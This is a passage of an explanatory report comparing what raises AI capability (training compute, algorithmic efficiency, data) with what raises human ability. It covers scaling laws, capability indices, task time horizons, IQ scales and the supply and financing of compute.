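# What raises machine capability and what raises human ability: compute, algorithms and data compared with education and intelligence augmentation

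## How gains in ability are measured in machines and in people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable when developers use more computation to train them, find better training methods, or supply more or better data. People become more able through schooling, better health and better tools. Changes to the brain itself can also help, but their effects are small or still prospective. To study these improvements, AI researchers count arithmetic operations and compare models' test scores, while psychologists and economists count years of school and IQ points. Comparing the two kinds of improvement requires some knowledge of how models are built and how far each field's measurements can be trusted.

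### How a language model is made

Most leading AI systems are language models. A language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next.

A new model starts with random parameters, so its predictions are useless. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run a very large body of text through the model and, after each batch, adjust every parameter slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

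Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token: two for the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four for working out the corrections. This gives the usual approximation, training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, which the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* also uses. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

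Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly, which is some way from a useful assistant. In reinforcement learning (RL), the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of checks. A scoring rule grades the attempts, and developers adjust the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

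After training, the model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires computation, known as inference compute. Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which multiplies the compute used. Developers also add software called a "scaffold" that lets models search the web, run a program, read the result and try again. A single score on a hard test therefore mixes the effects of pretraining, RL, reasoning time and tools.

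### Three levers and one formula

Developers have three levers: compute, algorithms and data. The standard way to add up their effects takes compute as its currency. Suppose a new method lets a developer reach last year's performance with a third of last year's training compute. The method then has a compute efficiency gain of three. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the definition that follows from this:

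effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If a developer quadruples training compute while methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. The two factors multiply, so their logarithms add. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that models' overall test performance rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Each doubling of effective compute therefore seems likely to raise performance by about the same amount, whether it comes from more compute or more efficient methods.

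Dividing gains in machine capability between training compute and efficiency leaves no separate place for data. Training compute already reflects the quantity of data, since more tokens require more operations. Data quality is counted under efficiency. If a developer filters junk out of the training text and the model improves with the same compute, the improvement counts as an efficiency gain even though no algorithm has changed. Epoch AI therefore prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress", and suspects that better data explains most of it. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain are mostly several-fold and very uncertain, and they combine the effects of better data and better algorithms.

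The formula has other weaknesses. It treats an improvement as worth the same factor at every scale of training, though the factor may vary with scale. It also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. Most estimates capture improvements in reinforcement learning poorly, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it.

### Yardsticks for machines

The measure closest to the training process is pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and one that always gives it a quarter has a loss of 1.39. The exponential of the loss, called perplexity, is easier to interpret.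 These two models have perplexities of 2 and 4, meaning they are as uncertain as if they were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Such figures are hard to compare between companies because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they change with the data set and with how the text is cut into tokens. A larger limitation is that pretraining loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

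A benchmark measures the finished model with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule. It can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. GPT-2, a model from 2019, is far better than its predecessor, but Ho and colleagues note that both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Similarly, two strong models of different quality will both come close to full marks on an easy test. Developers can also tune a model to a popular benchmark. Even without such tuning, scores show little about how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on why AI progress lacks a proper scale, remarks that scoring six out of ten rather than four does not make anyone 50% better at maths.

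The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around the narrow range by stitching many benchmarks together. Its mathematics comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model receives a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 on the index should score 59% on the shallow one and 72% on the steep one. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on the shallow benchmark and 13 on the steep one.

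A computer searches for the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that together best reproduce all the known scores. Models that took several of the same tests make it possible to put the results on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four informative scores before it rates a model, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150. In a list that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI rates the original GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 126, with a plausible range from 115 to 133. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

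Pretraining loss misses some differences in ability that the index measures. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but AECI scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower, and therefore better, loss of 0.876, but its AECI score of 137 is below o1's.

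The index reduces a model's uneven skills to one number. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires reading images. The spacing of the scale is also partly a choice. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis objects that this spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, and that other curves would fit the data about as well but space the models differently. The ranking would hardly change, but claims about the speed of progress are less secure. Epoch AI finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared around then, and Lewis calculates that they separate models about 1.5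 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the tests, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. To set the task lengths, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

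A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are tidy and self-contained, and the hired professionals start without prior context, like a new employee. Someone who already knows the project would need less time.

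Models are also starting to exceed what the test can measure reliably. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR moved to this suite, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting a single statistical mistake later lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

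Time horizons grow exponentially and the ECI grows roughly linearly, mostly because they measure AI progress on different scales. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, about five points on it corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. Lewis shows that if horizons were read literally as amounts of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to its successor, Opus 4.6 (719 minutes), would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the step is about 1.3, which is much more plausible.

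### Yardsticks for people

An IQ score looks like a quantity, but it reflects a person's rank in a population. A test-maker gives the test to a large sample of the population, orders the raw scores, and maps the order onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their mean). An IQ of 115 means a better result than about 84% of people, and 130 means better than about 98%. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by stipulation, as Lewis says of classical tests. The scale has no meaningful zero, so IQ scores can't show that one person is "50% smarter" than another.

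If every adult in a country doubled their vocabulary, the average IQ score would still be 100 once the test-maker drew up new norms. To measure a change in a whole population, researchers have to score the new results against the old norms.

Studies of teaching, drugs or training usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.2 on an IQ test is three points, enough to lift an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The same gain gives a larger effect size in a group whose scores vary less. A course that adds five marks has an effect size of 0.5 in a mixed-ability school where the standard deviation is ten marks, and 1.0 in a selective school where it is five.

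IQ scores are used to estimate general intelligence, or *g*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary and mental rotation. Psychologists use *g* to mean the common factor that statistical analysis extracts from these correlations. They infer it from differences between people, since no test measures it directly.

A score on any one test reflects *g*, but also narrower abilities, knowledge, practice and luck, so an intervention can raise the score without raising *g*. Most people can repeat about seven digits after one hearing. Memory athletes train themselves to repeat hundreds, but Lewis notes that this does not turn them into general superintelligences. To argue that *g* itself has risen, a researcher needs gains across many unpractised tests, with larger gains on the tests that depend more on *g*. Improvement on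 tasks unlike the practised ones is called far transfer, and it is a much harder standard to meet than a higher score on one test. AI developers face a similar problem when a model does well on a benchmark that resembles its training data.

### No common unit

IQ points and machine scores have no common unit. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because Epoch AI chose a scale that puts it there; on the scale that Ho and colleagues first used, the same model scored 2.65. Both kinds of score give a position within a population, which is people for IQ and models for ECI. Each scale works because the members of its population are built alike. Lewis argues that if people took the AI benchmarks and models took the IQ tests, a common factor would still appear but would be much weaker.

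Time horizons come closest to a common measure for machines and people because they are expressed in human working time, but the length of a task depends on who is timed. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks drawn from maintaining METR's own code. A longer horizon shows that a model can do harder tasks of a certain kind, but it doesn't show how a year of school compares with a tenfold increase in compute.

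The factors that raise machine capability and human ability can be compared by how they work, how fast they produce gains on their own measures, and what stops them. Writers on AI often take a shortcut by pairing each machine factor with a human one. These pairings are hypotheses, and each could be wrong for a different reason.

| In machines | In people | Why the pairing is tempting | What would count against it |
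|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Schooling | Both turn examples and correction into lasting skill | Very different amounts of material needed for the same skill |
| Number of parameters | Brain size | Both seem to limit how much a learner can store | Size explains little of the difference in ability |
| Reasoning time | Deliberation | Both spend effort on the question at hand | Extra time stops helping at very different points |
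| Software tools | Calculators, notes, search engines | Both move work outside the mind or model | The tool weakens the skill of one user and leaves the other's intact |

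## Training compute: what more of it buys and what limits its supply

A developer with more compute for pretraining can train a model with more parameters, train it on more text, or both. These are the only options because training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. More parameters lower the loss because a small model can store only the most common patterns in text, such as grammar and well-known facts. More tokens lower it because rare patterns appear too rarely in a small sample for training to distinguish them from coincidence.

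### The Chinchilla law and a tenfold increase in compute

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured both effects. They trained more than 400 models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with over 16 billion, gave them between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

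E is the loss that would remain however large the model and however much text it was trained on, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model that the same team trained to test it.

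The constants published in 2022 were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart, refitted the formula and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The 2022 fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and rounding had made the published values less accurate. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with the original team's two other methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

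For a fixed budget, the best split is the one at which 1% more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as 1% more tokens. At any other split, the developer could gain by moving compute from one to the other. In symbols, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The number of tokens is then C/(6N). The table applies the refitted constants to a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Chinchilla, and to budgets 10, 100 and 1,000 times that size.

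| Training compute (FLOP) | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.76 × 10²⁴ | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁵ | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 trillion | 38.5 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

With ten times the compute, the developer should use about 3.3 times as many parameters and 3.1 times as many tokens. The sum of the two penalties then falls by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. The next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the penalties by a smaller amount. Halving the penalties takes about 49 times the compute.

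The loss falls less if the developer splits the extra compute unevenly. Putting the whole tenfold increase into parameters and keeping the same text would lower the loss to 1.930 instead of 1.921. With the text fixed at 1.3 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could not get below 1.894.

These figures are approximate. With the unrounded 2022 constants, the first fall is 0.067 instead of 0.053. The lower rows are also long extrapolations, since the largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

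### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A fall of 0.053 in the loss can reflect a large improvement on a few tokens, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most are easy. After "the United States of", almost any model gives "America" a high probability, and a better model can hardly improve on that. The improvement has to come from harder tokens, such as the result of a calculation. If the whole fall came from one token in fifty, the loss on those tokens would drop by about 2.6, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 14. A model that had given the right result a probability of 5% might now give it 70%.

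Long tasks magnify small improvements further. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task in about 12% of attempts. At 97% per step, it succeeds in 54% of attempts. On a test scored only on the final answer, this jump can look like a new ability, though accuracy on each step has improved only modestly.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The refitted formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.026 below Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which was more than seven points better than Gopher. The formula predicts only the average loss, not which abilities will improve or when.

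### How developers learned to spend compute

The idea that computation matters more than ingenuity is older than the formula. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods able to use ever more computation had repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge of a subject, including in chess, Go and speech recognition.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. This gave developers a reason to pay for a huge training run before knowing how it would turn out.

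The advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" on how to divide compute between model size and data held up less well. For a tenfold increase in compute, the paper recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Developers followed this advice, and by early 2022 most of the largest models had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

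Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mistake to how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually so that a model settles by the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and treated losses from partway through, when the rate was still high, as the results of shorter runs. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with their own schedules, and data seemed to matter less than it does. Many of the models in the earlier work were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

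Most developers no longer aim for twenty tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A model half the size costs about half as much to run, so a company that expects millions of users will often train a smaller model on far more text than this ratio recommends. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bi and others in which better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

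A better formula may also replace this one. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the kind of interaction between model size and data that Kaplan and colleagues used. Its formula has smaller errors in most of the tests. With one partial set of training runs, it cut the error on the most distant extrapolations by a factor of about six, but with the full set the improvement was slight.

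### How fast compute is growing

Analysts count AI computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it had grown about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

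The largest sites have grown faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with about 100,000 H100 equivalents, and in May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months.

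Compute spending by the two leading developers has grown at a similar or faster pace. It has increased fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures cover all uses of compute, including serving customers, so they don't measure how fast training runs have grown.

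A company's compute can grow faster than the world's total only if the company's share of that total rises. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier, which was 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing what appears in people's social media feeds. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a 20% share and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world total.

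### How a laboratory divides its compute

Researchers test ideas in many smaller training runs before the final run that produces the model customers use. Hoffmann and colleagues trained 400 models this way, and their largest runs at a fixed budget used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Serving customers also takes compute for as long as a model is on sale.

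Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing gives an unusually detailed view of how the company divides its compute between R&D and serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that compute cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of that, or $2.38 billion. The outlet estimates that free access took up to $640 million and that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving paying customers had accounted for up to 44%. Revenue rose fourteenfold over that year, so customers paid for much more compute while using a smaller share of it.

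The estimate combines final training runs with experiments. Anthropic has published some figures on its research compute, but they divide it between safety and capability work rather than between training runs and experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes compute allocation among three things that the company thinks the public should be able to track. Aditya Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. One week is also a short sample, because the company's needs change around each big training run.

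The same chips can switch between training models and serving users. At Project Rainier, an Amazon system with a million chips for Anthropic, most of the chips were serving users in October 2025. Some of them ran training in the evening and paused it during the day, when user demand rose, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025).

### What holds back supply

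Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", and described a huge shortage of power and labour. *Future in motion*, by Muppidi and Huang, reports that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, enough electricity for all the homes in Chicago, and aims to double that in 2027. Worldwide, AI draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

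Much of the difficulty with electricity is delivering it to a particular site. A data centre needs a large grid connection, permits and heavy electrical equipment, and each can take longer than constructing the building. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Developers have partly worked around the problem. Anthropic is leasing space at five sites from several builders, who can work in parallel, and has looked at converting old coal plants. Project Rainier spreads its chips over three states.

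Chip production is growing quickly, but demand is growing faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about two million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65%, and the average chip was also more powerful. The shortage shows in hourly rental prices, which normally fall as newer chips arrive but had risen by about 30% by May 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, which still did not buy enough compute to meet demand.

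AI processors also need fast memory beside them, because a chip can't use parameters in a calculation until they reach it. A shortage of memory chips could delay a data centre that already had its processors. Anthropic warns investors in its filing about possible shortages of chips and data centre equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

There is more dispute about whether money also limits the supply of compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that it does not yet, citing nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's building programme. When Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, it had annualised revenue of under $9 billion. The biggest loan, of $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic,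 whose rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without the guarantee, at 8.5%, so some investors will take the risk directly if the return is high enough.

The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper, but it leaves part of the risk with Broadcom, which itself depends on AI sales. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Broadcom would lose orders just as lenders called on it to pay. The biggest builders of data centres also have less spare cash than before. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together were about to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in.

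Anthropic's accounts support both views. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was more than twice its compute costs, but by the third quarter those costs had risen to 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Far larger bills are coming. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion of deals in the filing, some of which Anthropic can cancel, while Muppidi and Huang put the total at $895.4 billion through 2045, most of it binding. The five largest deals alone would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate, so lenders are counting on continued growth.

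Serving users competes with training for the same compute. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and it has limited free use and raised some prices. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* lists frequent outages in the first half of 2026 and at least three occasions when attempts to save compute accidentally made the company's coding tool worse. The falling share of compute that goes to serving suggests that Anthropic restricted customers' use before it restricted compute for research. It can't do so indefinitely, since revenue from customers has to pay for training.

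Using each chip better partly offsets the limits on chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve agents (models that work through long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Comparison with the 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI examined limits from electricity, chip production, data, and the unavoidable delays inside a very large training system, and expected the first two to be the tightest. Two years later, companies still complain most about shortages of electricity and chips.

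A rough calculation suggests that the largest sites are nearly on track to meet the forecast. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. The 760,000 H100 equivalents at Prometheus could therefore carry out about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Meta's planned Hyperion site, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, could carry out about 1.3 × 10²⁸ in the same time. The forecast run is about 16 times larger than that. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, one site could complete such a run in 100 days from about the spring of 2030, and several linked sites could do it sooner.

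Money looks like a more serious obstacle than it did in 2024. Epoch AI now expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require this spending to more than double annually, even as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, compute would probably keep growing but more slowly, since even flat spending would add chips every year.

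Developers have also not been using their largest sites for single, very large training runs. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a twentieth of what Prometheus could deliver in 100 days.

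## Algorithms: how much better the methods have become

Better methods let a developer train a better model with the same number of operations. This helps explain how Claude models kept improving in 2026, although most used far less compute than the largest data centres could have supplied. Estimates of how fast methods improve range from about 1.2-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because researchers count different things as a method and hold different things fixed.

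### The efficiency gain from a single change

An ordinary ("dense") language model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces much of the network with many smaller blocks, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them per token, plus one more that processes every token. The model can store knowledge in all its experts but runs only the active ones, which reduces the computation per token.

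Researchers measure the efficiency gain by training dense and mixture-of-experts models of several sizes and comparing the compute each kind needs to reach the same loss.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, adopt a roughly twofold gain from earlier research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two much higher measurements, a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP from one group and a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP from another, and both gains kept growing with compute. Estimates can therefore differ even for a well-known change, and the gain may depend on the size of the training run.

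### The historical estimate

Testing every change this way would be slow and costly, and companies keep some of their methods secret. Researchers usually estimate a yearly rate from finished models instead, by measuring how much of the improvement remains after accounting for compute.

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Its team gathered more than 400 models and could use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. For these they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. They took the Chinchilla formula and added the release date, Y, measured from a base year Y₀:

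L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

The constants a and b measure how fast the two penalties shrink each year for reasons other than larger models and more text. The team left out E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. Suppose α is 0.3 and better methods shrink the parameter penalty by 10% in a year. Without those methods, a developer would need 1.42 times as many parameters for the same reduction. If the saving in tokens is the same, the two factors multiply to about two, so the compute needed for a given loss halves in a year.

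In the real data, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold gain a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, two- to sixfold. Epoch AI reports that a recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

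The team combined its ten best-fitting formulas and extrapolated a total algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Measured in doublings, compute therefore accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. When the team instead compared particular pairs of models, it attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

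The data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold, so the total depends on the formula. Developers also adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found differences of up to 61-fold in the compute that different developers' techniques require for the same capability. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that ignoring such differences could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

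### Accounting for the gain, change by change

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual changes behind the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations, putting an older version of one component back into a modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. They tested the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into corrections), the normalisation (which keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range), the way the model keeps track of word order, and a few other components. Almost every change reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

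Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the earlier type of network, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured gain from the whole package was only 7.9-fold. Steven Byrnes, whose account comes later in this section, suggests that the components in each package suit one another, so replacing one does disproportionate damage. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the 7.9 by gains from the literature: about two for mixture-of-experts, 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and three for better training text. The total came to 76-fold, roughly 290 times too small to explain the overall gain.

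The missing part seems to come mainly from one switch. Before 2017 the usual language model was an LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. The Transformer, which replaced it, can consult all the earlier tokens in a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted these curves to the results, where C is training compute in FLOP:

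- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067
- 2017-style Transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

A Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening. Adding all the later components barely changed the exponent that measures this rate, from 0.089 to 0.093. The changes researchers made after 2017 therefore give roughly the same gain at every scale, at least in these experiments.

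### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose developers adopt the 2017-style Transformer in year 0, then quadruple their training compute every year but never improve their methods. Setting the Transformer's loss curve equal to the LSTM's gives the compute an LSTM would have needed for the same loss.

| Year | Compute used by the Transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM |
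|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62× |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 98× |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 155× |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²² | 245× |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 9.9 × 10²² | 386× |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 6.2 × 10²³ | 608× |

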